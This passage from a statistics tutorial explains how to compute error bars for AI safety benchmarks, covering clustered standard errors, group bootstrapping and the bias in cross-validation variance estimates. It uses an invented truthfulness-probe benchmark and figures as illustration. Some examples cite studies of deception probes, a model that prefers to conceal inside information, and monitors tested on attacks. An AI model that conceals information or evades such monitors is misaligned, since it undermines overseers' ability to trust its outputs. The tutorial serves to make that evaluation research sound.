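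The probe made 72 mistakes in 480 rows. Suppose they fell like this:

| Mistakes on the question | Questions | D for each question | Contribution to Σ D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 0.6 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 13 | −0.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 14 | −1.4 | 27.4 |
| 3 | 5 | −2.4 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 4 | −3.4 | 46.2 |

The contributions add up to 134.8, so the clustered standard error is √134.8/480 = 0.0242, or 2.42 percentage points, compared with 1.63 from the binomial formula. More than half of the variance comes from the nine questions where the probe got at least three rows wrong.

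The same figures give the intra-question correlation. The variances of the individual rows account for 480 × 0.1275 = 61.2 of the 134.8. The other 73.6 comes from the 1,440 ordered pairs of rows that share a question, or 0.051 per pair. Dividing this by the variance of a row, 0.1275, gives a correlation of 0.40. The shortcut gives 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, so the standard error is again 1.63 × √2.2 = 2.42 points. The effective sample size is 480/2.2, or about 218 rows, and the 95% interval widens from 85% ± 3.2 points to 85% ± 4.7.

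An easy check is to average the four rows for each question first. Each question then scores 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and these 120 scores have a standard deviation of 0.265. Dividing by √120 gives a standard error of 2.42 points, without a clustered formula. This works because every question has the same number of rows. If the number varied, a plain average of the question scores would still weight every question equally and could differ from the accuracy over rows.

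Repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent either, which is why Miller averages them before calculating the standard error.

The clustered interval is a normal approximation, so it can fail near 100%. One remedy is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. With an effective sample size of 218 and 85% accuracy, this gives 79.7% to 89.1%. If the probe gets all 480 rows right, the clustered standard error is zero and the correlation between rows can't be estimated, but the researcher can count questions instead. With no failures in 120 questions, the share of questions with any mistake is below 2.5% with 95% confidence. The same bound applies to the error rate per row, which can't be higher than that share. Treating the 480 rows as independent would have given a bound of 0.6%.

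### How much grouping matters in real benchmarks

Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Effective sample size |
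|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Solving the shortcut for the correlation gives very roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The DROP figure is probably too high, because a few passages with many questions raise the variance more than the average group size suggests. DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, but ignoring the groups makes the error bar three times too narrow on DROP and hardly matters on RACE-H. This difference would be hard to guess from the dataset descriptions, so the correlation has to be measured.

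Some safety benchmarks already do this. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents break European Union law when carrying out ordinary requests. Its developers made 600 requests by rewording 60 originals, and ran each request ten times. They averaged the ten runs, clustered the 600 averages by original request, and reported both the clustered and the ordinary interval. Readers can compare the two intervals to see how much information the rewordings add.

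Clustered intervals work as intended when there are many groups. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) simulated datasets of 10,000 rows in groups of about 3 to 100 rows, 500 times for each group size. The clustered intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the groups contained it too rarely.

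### When the correlation is negative

The probe can get some rows of a question right and others wrong for the same reason. Suppose something about a question, such as its topic, makes the probe score all four options too high. The probe labels options above the threshold as true, so it gets the true options right and may get the false ones wrong.

A simple econometric model from *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes this. A shock to the whole group affects each row i with its own weight λᵢ, so the covariance between rows i and j of the group is λᵢλⱼ. In their example, a teacher affects some pupils in a classroom more than others. In a truthfulness benchmark, an upward shift helps the true options and hurts the false ones, so their weights have opposite signs and the covariance between them is negative.

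In the extreme case, a probe responds only to the question and gives all four options the same label, so it always gets exactly two of the four right. Its accuracy would be 50% on any set of questions, so its true standard error is zero, but the binomial formula would give 2.3 points. The intra-question correlation is −1/3, which makes the design effect zero.

For a useful probe the result is less clear, because two true options (or two false ones) still tend to succeed or fail together. Of the six pairs of options in a question, four are mixed and two are of the same kind. The outcome depends on how far the scores shift:

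| How the 72 mistakes fall | Intra-question correlation | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|
| One mistake on each of 72 questions | −0.18 | 1.12 points |
| No relation between rows | 0 | 1.63 points |
| Two mistakes on each of 36 questions | 0.22 | 2.09 points |

A moderate shift pushes one false option over the threshold and gives the first pattern, while a large shift pushes both over and gives the last. At 85% accuracy the correlation can't be lower than −0.18, so the binomial error bar can be at most about 45% too wide. Differences in difficulty between questions raise the correlation. If each question has one true and one false statement, every pair is mixed, so a shared shift always makes the accuracy more precise than it looks. For a similar reason, Schwarz's intervals for AUROC on matched pairs of requests were narrower than those from the standard formula.

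The same shift widens the error bars for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because the first uses only true options and the second only false ones. If the probe that responds only to the question labels every option true for half of the questions, its detection rate is 50%, and it gets the two true options of any question both right or both wrong. The correct standard error is then 4.6 points, while the binomial formula gives 3.2. Each metric therefore needs its own clustered calculation, since one dataset can need a narrower error bar for accuracy and wider ones for the detection and false-alarm rates.

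Clustered formulas account for negative correlation without any changes, but a basic *mixed-effects model* can't. Such a model gives every group its own random level of difficulty and estimates the variance of these levels, which can't be below zero. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) relates this model to Miller's formula. The two agree if all pairs within a group are equally correlated. If some passages have much more repetitive questions than others, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the model approximates it with one pooled figure.

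### Resampling whole questions

To account for groups, the researcher bootstraps by resampling questions instead of rows. For the invented benchmark, the researcher draws 120 questions at random from the 120, with replacement, and includes all four rows of every question drawn. A question drawn twice contributes its rows twice. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

For accuracy, the bootstrap results will have a standard deviation of about 2.42 points, the same as the formula gives. The bootstrap is more useful for metrics with no simple clustered formula. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used it for effects that are the product of two estimated coefficients. Every question in the invented benchmark has both true and false options, so every resample has both classes. In a benchmark where each scenario is entirely honest or entirely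 deceptive, the researcher should stratify the resampling by class.

Several recent studies of probes and deception work this way, with different units. Kirin resamples questions when measuring how well a probe predicts whether a model's answers are correct. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tests whether probes trained on an agent's normal work can spot its incorrect tool calls when it is under attack. Each task produces several tool calls, so Bhandari and Lingthep resampled tasks 10,000 times and kept each task's records together. One AUROC of 0.431 comes from 309 tool calls, but those calls come from at most 96 tasks, so it is weaker evidence than 309 independent calls would be.

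*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) measures whether a language model prefers to conceal inside information. It asks about each scenario in several wordings, some with the yes and no answers reversed. The answers for a scenario all start from the same saved state of the model, so the study resamples whole scenarios. Resampling the answers individually would treat rewordings as new evidence.

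As with an estimated threshold, each resample should repeat any step that fits something to the test data. For each resample, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) refits the regression that adjusts its probe results for other influences, but keeps the probes themselves fixed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a function that resamples whole groups.

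### When there are few groups

Clustered intervals are also too narrow when there are few groups. The formula measures deviations from the observed average, which is always closer to the data than the true average is, and it estimates the spread between groups from only a few groups.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions in total. They drew an overall accuracy θ uniformly between 0 and 1, and a number d that controls how similar the groups are. They then drew each group's accuracy from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, which has mean θ. Under this model, scores on two questions in the same group have a correlation of 1/(d + 1). Neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal approximation reached its stated coverage on the small datasets. Only a Bayesian interval based on the same model did so at all sizes.

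To calculate that interval, the researcher draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their prior distributions. The number of correct answers in a group follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of the observed results for each pair. The researcher then resamples the θ values in proportion to these probabilities and takes the middle 95% of the resampled values as the interval. Bowyer and colleagues provide about ten lines of Python for this, which never took more than 0.2 seconds to run in their tests.

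As with the Beta interval, the simulation favours the method whose assumptions it shares. Coverage stayed close to ideal when Bowyer and colleagues used other distributions for θ, or fixed it at 50%, 80% or 95%, but they changed only θ in these checks. The prior for d implies strong correlation within groups, with a 50% chance of a correlation above 0.59, a 2% chance of one below 0.2, and no chance of a negative one. The method therefore seems best suited to small benchmarks where answers in the same group clearly tend to be right or wrong together. It could be misleading for true and false options of the same question.

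Economists have worked on the same problem for longer, often with data from a few dozen states or schools. Their usual correction has two parts. The researcher multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of groups, and replaces 1.96 with the value from a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. If the groups are the same size and their averages follow a bell curve, the correction has these effects:

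| Groups | t value | Margin grows by | Coverage without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 58% | 85% |
| 8 | 2.36 | 29% | 89% |
| 14 | 2.16 | 14% | 92% |
| 25 | 2.06 | 7% | 93% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 4% | 94% |
| 120 | 1.98 | 1% | 95% |

The correction is negligible for the 120 questions of the invented benchmark. Bootstrapping whole groups gives about the same coverage as the uncorrected formula, so it doesn't solve the problem. Part of Shkolnikov's study used only five scenarios, which allow 126 different resamples.

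*GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 groups, and puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. MacKinnon and colleagues reject a fixed minimum. They find that the corrected method is fairly reliable with 20 groups in favourable cases but fails with 200 in unfavourable ones. It fails mainly when groups differ greatly, especially in size. In one simulation they cite, a single group held half of the data, and a nominal 5% test gave close to 50% false positives with 201 groups. Very small groups do little harm, but they shouldn't count towards the total, so a benchmark with five large scenarios and 15 tiny ones effectively has five groups.

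For groups of unequal size, MacKinnon and colleagues favour a *jackknife*. The researcher leaves out one group at a time, recalculates the accuracy, and computes

SE² = ((G − 1)/G) × Σ (accuracy without group g − full accuracy)².

This method gives the same error bar as the G/(G − 1) correction when the groups are equal in size. With unequal groups, its error bar is usually wider and more reliable, though it can be too wide. The method also works for an AUROC. The recalculated values show whether one scenario is responsible for the result.

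### Choosing what to group by

Many datasets have several levels of grouping. Rows belong to questions, questions may come from templates, and templates may belong to topics. The level you group by can change the conclusion. Suppose again that the 120 invented questions came from eight templates, with 15 questions and 60 rows per template. Suppose also that the probe got 57, 56, 55, 54, 52, 49, 45 and 40 rows right on the eight templates. Grouping by template gives a corrected standard error of 3.5 points. With the t value for eight groups, the margin is 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 when grouping by question.

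Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that correlation within groups isn't a sufficient reason to cluster. The decision should depend on whether the researchers sampled whole groups from a larger population or assigned a treatment to whole groups. For a benchmark, it depends on whether someone building it again would use new templates or only new questions. The 4.7-point margin is appropriate if the claim is about new questions from the same eight templates, because the templates are fixed. If the claim is about truthfulness questions in general, the margin is 8.3 points, because someone else would have written different templates.

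A study outside safety shows how much clustering can matter. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a small language model over three rounds to predict what computer programs print, and repeated the process four times. The test used 889 programs that code had generated from 25 templates. When Schröder treated the programs as independent, the improvement in the third round was significant in all four repetitions. With standard errors clustered by template and corrections for having only 25 clusters, the 95% interval excluded zero in only one. In one of the other three, accuracy rose by 6.1 points, with a naive standard error of about 1.3 points and a clustered one that works out to about 3.9.

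Schröder describes the clustered interval as supporting a claim about programs from these templates. Abadie and colleagues' reasoning implies that it supports a broader claim, about programs from new templates of the same kind, and that it is wider than the narrower claim requires. A later test with 2,340 programs from 78 templates settled the matter better than any choice of formula could. The third round added 2.9 points, averaged over the four repetitions, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

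MacKinnon and colleagues compare two rules of thumb for choosing the level of grouping when the right one is unclear. One is to use the largest groups available, which is risky when this leaves only a few. The other is to calculate the standard error at each plausible level and report the largest, which can make intervals wider than necessary but is less likely to produce seriously overconfident results. In reviewing simulations, they found that grouping too finely generally leads to many false positives, and that adding more rows to the same groups makes this worse. Grouping too coarsely reduces precision and, with few groups, can also produce some false positives.

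For a safety benchmark, the unit that Baygin and colleagues recommend for splitting the data also seems sensible for computing the standard error, with a calculation one level up as a check. If the higher level has only a handful of groups, its standard error is very uncertain, and the researcher may do better to limit the claim to the existing templates or scenarios and report each one separately. Taking the larger standard error also protects against a clustered standard error that is smaller than the naive one by chance, which can easily happen with ten groups. With 120 questions and a known reason for negative correlation, the smaller standard error is legitimate.

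Groups can also cross instead of nesting. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), language models answered 116 survey questions in the role of up to 2,700 fictional people, so each row shares a question with some rows and a person with others. A monitor tested on 40 attacks, each under ten different system prompts, has the same structure. *Two-way clustering* covers both:

variance = (clustered by attack) + (clustered by prompt) − (clustered by each combination of the two).

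The subtraction avoids counting the same covariances twice. If each combination has one row, grouping by combination alone is the same as not grouping, so the last term is the naive variance. The smaller number of groups limits the precision, so the ten system prompts in this example would be the main constraint on a claim about new prompts, however many attacks the researcher added.

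## Why the variance of cross-validation cannot be estimated without bias

The clustered standard error of 2.42 points is calculated as if the truthfulness probe were fixed. In 10-fold cross-validation, however, the same 120 questions are used for both training and testing. A different set of questions would have changed both the test data and the ten trained probes, so the error bar has to account for both sources of variation.

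Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula using only the errors from one run can estimate the variance of cross-validation without bias for every kind of data. An *unbiased* estimator is right on average over repeated studies, though it may be too high or too low in any one of them. The proof needs only simple algebra and shows which part of the variance such formulas miss.

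### Three quantities

The theorem assumes independent units, so the units here are questions, not rows. Let eᵢ be the share of question i's four rows that the probe gets wrong when the question is in the test fold. The average of these errors, ē, is 0.15, which the researcher reports as 85% accuracy. The n = 120 questions are split into folds of m = 12.

The variance of ē depends on how every error varies with every other, which seems to require thousands of covariances. But if the questions are a random sample and the training procedure ignores their order, no question or fold differs from the others in advance. Any two questions in the same fold then have the same covariance, and so do any two questions in different folds. That leaves three quantities:

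| Quantity | Meaning | Ordered pairs it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| s² | Variance of one question's error | 120 (each question with itself) |
| w | Covariance of two questions in the same fold | 1,320 |
| g | Covariance of two questions in different folds | 12,960 |

Adding up all the pairs and dividing by n² gives

Var(ē) = s²/n + (m − 1)w/n + (n − m)g/n.

The within-fold covariance w arises because the same probe labels all 12 questions in a fold. If an unlucky training set produces a poor probe, that probe tends to do worse on all of them. w equals the variance of the probe's true accuracy across training sets, so it can't be negative.

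The between-fold covariance g has two sources. Any two of the ten training sets share 96 of their 108 questions, so the probes tend to be good or bad together. Each question also helps train the nine probes that aren't tested on it. A question with a wrong label, for instance, may count as an error for the probe tested on it and mislead the nine probes trained on it, which makes g larger. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, expect both covariances to be positive in most cases, but g can be negative.

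### The invented benchmark again

The errors on the 120 questions have a variance s² of 0.0701, the square of the standard deviation of 0.265 found earlier. The researcher can't calculate w and g from the results, so suppose that w = 0.001 and g = 0.0004. With this w, the true accuracy of probes trained on different sets of 108 questions has a standard deviation of about 3 points.

| Part of the variance | Value | Share |
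|---|---|---|
| s²/120 | 0.000584 | 56% |
| 11w/120 | 0.000092 | 9% |
| 108g/120 | 0.000360 | 35% |
| Total | 0.001036 | 100% |

The standard error is the square root of the total, or 3.2 points instead of 2.42. The 95% margin grows from 4.7 points to 6.3. If the assumed covariances are correct, the narrower interval would contain the true value only about 86% of the time. (The true value here is the average accuracy of probes trained on 108 questions.)

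Although g is less than 1% of s², it contributes over a third of the variance because it applies to 108 times as many pairs. Looking at a few pairs of questions would not reveal a correlation this weak.

### The proof

Suppose a formula estimates Var(ē) from the 120 errors. It could contain a constant, single errors, and products of two or more errors. The estimate is unbiased only if its average over repeated studies equals Var(ē) for every possible distribution of the data.

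Variances and covariances come from products of two errors, so an unbiased estimator must be a weighted sum of products eᵢeⱼ, including the squares eᵢ². Any other kind of term would add something to the estimator's expected value that the variance doesn't contain, which would make the estimate biased for some distributions.

The average of a product of two errors is their covariance plus μ², where μ is the expected error. If the formula gives a total weight of a to the squares, b to products from the same fold and c to products from different folds, its average is

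a(s² + μ²) + b(w + μ²) + c(g + μ²).

This has to equal s²/n + (m − 1)w/n + (n − m)g/n whatever the values of s², w, g and μ, which requires

a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n, c = (n − m)/n and a + b + c = 0.

The last condition makes μ² cancel out, because μ² is not part of the variance. But the weights a, b and c are all positive (in the example they are 1/120, 11/120 and 108/120, which add up to 1), so no formula can meet all four conditions.

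Leave-one-out cross-validation, where every fold contains one question, has the same problem. It has no products from the same fold, but the other two weights still add up to 1. If each question has only one row, so that every error is 0 or 1, s² is always μ(1 − μ) and the equations change slightly, but they still have no solution.

The formula's weights, 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, produce ē², the square of the average error, whose expected value is Var(ē) + μ². To estimate the variance without bias, the researcher would have to subtract an unbiased estimate of μ². If the errors were independent, the product of any two different errors would provide one, because its expected value would be μ². In cross-validation, each such product has expected value μ² + w or μ² + g, so there is no unbiased estimate of μ² to subtract.

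Formulas used in practice make μ² cancel by getting another weight wrong. A common one divides the standard deviation of the fold accuracies by the square root of the number of folds. It weights s² and w correctly but gives g a weight of −12/120 instead of 108/120, so its variance estimate is too low by g on average. In the example, it would give a standard error of about 2.5 points. Calculating the standard error from the 120 question scores gives about 2.4, and the variance estimate behind it is too low by the average covariance between two questions.

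### One run gives only one average

Bengio and Grandvalet also explain the result more intuitively, using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The 120 errors contain 110 independent comparisons between questions in the same fold, nine between folds, and one overall average. A researcher can estimate s² − w from the comparisons within folds and s² + 11w − 12g from those between folds. Estimating the variance of the overall average would require several values of it, and one run gives only one.

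Suppose the sample of questions happens to make all ten probes slightly worse. All the errors then rise together, which changes the average but none of the differences between questions or folds. The researcher can't tell that it has happened. Each of the following sets of values would therefore produce the same spread on average, with fold accuracies that have a standard deviation of about 8 points:

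| s² | w | g | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0697 | 0.0006 | 0 | 2.5 points |
| 0.0701 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 3.2 points |
| 0.0711 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 | 4.5 points |

Bengio and Grandvalet derive inequalities that limit g, but the limits are wide. With s² and w as in the middle row, g could be anywhere from −0.00075 to 0.0068, so the true standard error could be anywhere from zero to 8.2 points. They conclude that they cannot offer an estimator whose bias is small for all data.

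### Why repeated re-splitting does not help

Repeating the cross-validation 100 times with the questions shuffled into new folds, then measuring the spread of the 100 averages, does not give an unbiased estimate of the variance. All of these runs use the same 120 questions. If those questions are unusually easy, or unusually good for training, all 100 averages will be too high.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate the variance into *sampling variance*, which comes from the choice of dataset, and *split noise*, which comes from the random assignment to folds. For R repetitions of K-fold cross-validation, they show that

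variance = sampling variance + (split noise of one run)/R.

This holds exactly for scores that average over examples, such as accuracy. The spread between repeated runs estimates only the noise from how the data are split, and more repetitions do not change the sampling variance.

Suppose the split noise in the invented benchmark has a standard deviation of 1 point. One run has a total standard error of 3.2 points, and the choice of questions alone would produce 3.1. Averaging 100 runs reduces the total only to 3.1. A researcher who divided the 1-point spread by √100 would report a standard error of 0.1 points, about 30 times too small.

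Repetition can still improve the estimate itself. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) recommend that researchers "split repeatedly". In simulations that tested on 20% of the data each time, 200 random splits were as precise as a single split with about five times the test data for ridge regression, and 15 times for a method that draws new random features at every fit. On real image and text data, 20 splits were as precise as a single split with up to about 11 times the test data.

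These gains come only from reducing the noise of testing on a limited number of examples, and they level off because every split uses the same dataset. A linear probe most resembles ridge regression, the method that gained least. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation already tests on five times as much data as a single 20% split, so repeating it would probably add little for such a probe. Whatever the gain, the researcher still doesn't know how far the improved estimate is from the truth. Eve and colleagues cite a similar theorem by Nadeau and Bengio, which shows that for random splits, no unbiased estimator of the variance can be built from the individual test errors and their products.

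Changing the number of folds doesn't solve the problem either. O'Connell and Speiser show that, in large samples and under fairly general conditions, the number of folds has almost no effect on the variance, contrary to the common claim that more folds increase it because the training sets overlap more. Every question has the same total influence on training however many folds there are. Using more folds changes how the covariance is split between w and g, but the total stays about the same.

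### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is narrower than its title may suggest, because it rules out only estimators that are unbiased for every distribution and use just the errors from one run. An estimator that drops one of these requirements can still be useful.

An estimator that is biased in small samples could still be *consistent*, meaning that it converges to the right answer as the dataset grows. O'Connell and Speiser note that consistency requires some assumption beyond independent data. One possible assumption is *stability*, which roughly means that changing one training example hardly changes the trained model. In some cases the missing terms disappear. If a researcher trains a probe by logistic regression and evaluates it on the same loss that the training minimised, the simple formula is correct in large samples. This doesn't cover evaluating the probe by accuracy, because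 logistic regression minimises a different loss.

An estimator could also be *conservative*, meaning too large on average. One is easy to find, since ē² always overestimates the variance on average. In the example, it would give a standard error of 15 points, which is safe but too large to be useful. A good conservative estimator has to be much closer to the true variance.

A third option is to change the procedure and average the results over all possible training sets of a given size. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues, 2013) shows that the variance of this average has an unbiased estimator if the dataset contains at least two more examples than twice the training set size. With 120 questions, the training set can contain at most 59.

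The limit comes from the need to estimate μ². Two separate groups of 60 questions, each split into 59 for training and one for testing, give two independent errors whose product averages exactly μ², which ordinary cross-validation can't provide. Even two-fold cross-validation, which trains on 60 questions, is just over the limit. The disadvantage of staying under the limit is that the result describes probes trained on 59 questions, which may be clearly worse than probes trained on 108. Nested cross-validation, which runs one cross-validation inside another, keeps the training sets larger but needs many more fits.

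*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that judging a training procedure from limited data is fundamentally hard without assumptions. Assuming that the procedure is stable doesn't help unless the assumed stability is so strong that the trained models hardly vary. Judging one trained model is easy with enough fresh test data, which is a good reason to freeze a probe and write new questions for it when a safety claim concerns that particular probe.

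### How large the missing part can be

This problem would not matter if w and g were always negligible. To test whether they are, Bengio and Grandvalet simulated many datasets so they could measure the true variance and its three parts. They fitted a linear regression with 30 inputs and used 10-fold cross-validation.

With small samples, the covariance between folds, g, contributed a large part of the variance. As the samples grew, the fitted models became more alike, and s² accounted for most of the remaining variance. The researchers then added outliers by drawing 5% of the examples from a distribution with 100 times the variance. With these outliers, g and s² contributed similar amounts, even with 20 examples per input. The simple formula can therefore fail even on a large dataset if a few unusual examples can change the trained model.

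Bengio and Grandvalet conclude that ignoring the covariances can bias the variance estimate by about as much as the variance itself, even with large samples. The covariances assumed for the invented benchmark are somewhat more moderate, since s² still accounts for 56% of the total.

Bates and colleagues simulated a case closer to a probe, using datasets with 90 observations and 1,000 features, of which only four affected the label. They trained a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and calculated the usual 90% interval from the errors in 10-fold cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of 10%. The estimated variance was about 2.65 times too small, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A 95% interval with the variance underestimated by the same factor would miss about 23% of the time.

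In further simulations they varied the size of the problem. The last column shows how often the nominal 90% intervals missed the average error rate over training sets:

| Observations | Features | Lowest achievable error | Intervals that missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 33% | 17% |
| 100 | 20 | 23% | 12% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 22% | 22% |
| 90 | 1,000 | 22% | 30% |
| 90 | 1,000, with neighbouring features correlated | 13% | 31% |

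The problem was mild with 20 features and serious with 1,000, and more than doubling the number of observations only partly fixed it. The exact shortfall is hard to predict. In a similar test with 500 features and a numerical outcome, intervals missed 16% of the time with 50 observations and 30% with 100. Multiplying every cross-validated error bar by 1.6 would therefore widen some too much and others too little.

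### Why probes resemble the difficult case

A probe on a small benchmark also has far more features than examples. The invented probe has about nine features per training row, or 38 per training question, compared with 12 per training observation in the simulation with 90 observations. Many sets of weights fit the training rows equally well, and the choice between them depends on details of the sample. If a different sample leads to clearly different weights, the probe's true accuracy can vary too, which increases w and usually g. Bates and colleagues warn that stability may fail with many features or few observations, so a small probe study can't simply rely on results that assume stability.

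The simulation is only partly comparable to training a probe. Its training procedure had to find four useful features among 1,000 unrelated ones and could easily pick the wrong ones, whereas activation values are often strongly correlated and many of them may carry the same signal. The usual penalty for a probe also spreads the weight across correlated features rather than choosing a few, which should make the probe more stable. When the signal is very strong, as in the arithmetic study where the AUROC was about 0.99, almost any training sample should produce a good probe, and the covariances should be small. The covariances probably matter most for weak signals and small datasets, where the result is already in doubt.

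The missing variance also affects AUROC. DeLong's formula treats the trained probe as fixed, and O'Connell and Speiser show that with cross-validation it leaves out the variation from training. The standard error of 0.014 calculated earlier for the repeated lie-detection study (AUROC 0.9365) leaves it out too. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, the omitted terms made up 45% of the main part of the variance for the Brier score, a measure of how accurate predicted probabilities are. They also point out that these terms can be negative, in which case the usual error bar is too wide.

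## Choosing an interval for a cross-validated result

No formula can give an unbiased estimate of the variance of cross-validation from a single run, but a researcher still has to report some interval. Methods differ in how many probes they train, what they assume, and which quantity their intervals are meant to contain. Which methods suit a given claim depends on that quantity.

### What cross-validation estimates

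After 10-fold cross-validation on the invented truthfulness benchmark, the developers would normally train a final probe on all 120 questions. The 85% could estimate either the performance of this final probe or the average performance of probes trained the same way on other possible sets of 120 questions. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary least-squares regression, cross-validation estimates the average better than it estimates the performance of the final model.

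Their proof assumes that the outcomes follow a linear model with normally distributed noise. The fitted coefficients are then statistically independent of the residuals, which are the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted values. The fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation result depends only on the residuals. For a given set of inputs, the result therefore contains no information about whether this model is better or worse than usual. If a second team measured new outcomes for the same inputs, its cross-validation result would estimate the error of the first team's model just as well as the first team's own result.

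Probes are usually trained using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which the proof doesn't cover. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the cross-validation result and the error of the model in hand, but the result still estimated the average error slightly more precisely than it estimated that model's error. With a penalty, the result correlated weakly with the error of the model in hand.

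Later work suggests that how much the distinction matters depends on the learning method. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 kinds of interval on 19 sources of data. The learning method and the data had more influence than the resampling method on which of the two quantities was estimated more precisely, and the intervals contained each quantity about equally often. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues expect the difference to be negligible for simple learning methods whose error settles quickly as the amount of data grows, and possibly substantial for flexible ones with many features.

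For the invented benchmark, with the covariances assumed earlier, the cross-validated accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 points as an estimate of the average. The true accuracy of individual probes varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the two errors are unrelated, as in the least-squares case, they combine to 4.5 points. The 95% margin is then 6.3 points for a claim about the training procedure and 8.8 points for a claim about the final probe.

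Each of the ten probes was trained on 108 questions, so under both readings the 85% is probably slightly lower than what a probe trained on all 120 would score.

### Intervals from the spread across folds

Many papers calculate the margin as 1.96 times the standard deviation of the fold accuracies, divided by the square root of the number of folds. This gives 4.9 points for the invented benchmark, compared with 4.7 from the question scores. Both margins leave out the covariance between folds.

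*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) tested such intervals on about 1,800 real tabular datasets. Roth withheld half of each dataset, ran 5-fold cross-validation on the rest, and checked whether the 95% interval contained the AUROC on the withheld half. It did so only 55% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with the t value for five folds raised this to 70%. In a follow-up with three repetitions of cross-validation, using the standard deviation across folds without dividing it gave 87%, and Roth recommends this method.

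These figures make cross-validation look worse than it is, because the AUROC on the withheld half is also an estimate. It has about as much sampling error as the cross-validated AUROC, so even a perfect 95% interval for the true AUROC would contain the withheld-half AUROC only about 83% of the time. The simple interval also uses a standard deviation computed from only five folds, which is noisy. Together, these two problems would reduce its coverage of the withheld-half AUROC to about 76% even if the folds were independent. About half of the shortfall from 95% to 55% is therefore not caused by overlapping training sets.

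The same correction makes Roth's recommended interval look wider than necessary. The interval describes the spread between tests of only 12 questions, so in the invented benchmark it would be 85% ± 15.6 points, when the true margin is 6.3 points.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

In 2003, Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction for repeated random splits. The researcher splits the data at random J times, trains and tests a probe on each split, and calculates the variance S² of the J accuracies. If any two accuracies have correlation ρ, the correct squared standard error of their average is

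SE² = S² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Nobody can estimate ρ from these results, so Nadeau and Bengio set it equal to the share of the data used for testing. This gives

SE² = S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train),

and the margin uses the t value with J − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten splits with 10% of the data in each test set, the bracket is 1/10 + 1/9 instead of 1/10, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.11, or 1.45.

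Two random test sets of 12 questions from 120 share 1.2 questions on average, and this overlap would make ρ exactly 10%, the chosen value, if every training set produced the same probe. The correction therefore accounts for overlapping test sets but does not separately account for differences between trained probes. O'Connell and Speiser show that, like the simple formula, the correction is right in large samples if the model minimises the reported loss. Probe accuracy does not meet this condition. When it isn't met, the correction can be too large or too small, unless the training effects happen to cancel.

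With the covariances assumed for the invented benchmark, 25 random splits would give a corrected standard error of about 3.0 points, but the true value would be 3.4. The true value is higher than the 3.2 for 10-fold cross-validation because random splits test some questions more often than others. Adding more splits wouldn't bring the corrected standard error in line with the true one, because the corrected one would approach 2.5 points, close to the uncorrected standard error from the question scores, while the true one would approach 3.1.

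Many researchers apply the correction to ordinary folds, whose test sets don't overlap. The factor of 1.45 wasn't derived for that case, but it makes some allowance for the missing covariance. The invented benchmark needs a factor of about 1.3, while the hardest simulation by Bates and colleagues needed 1.6. Applying the correction to the ten fold accuracies gives a standard error of 3.7 points and, with the t value of 2.26, a margin of 8.3. Multiplying the steadier standard error from the question scores by 1.45 gives a standard error of 3.5 and a margin of 6.9. This is a reasonable rough adjustment for a published result that nobody can rerun.

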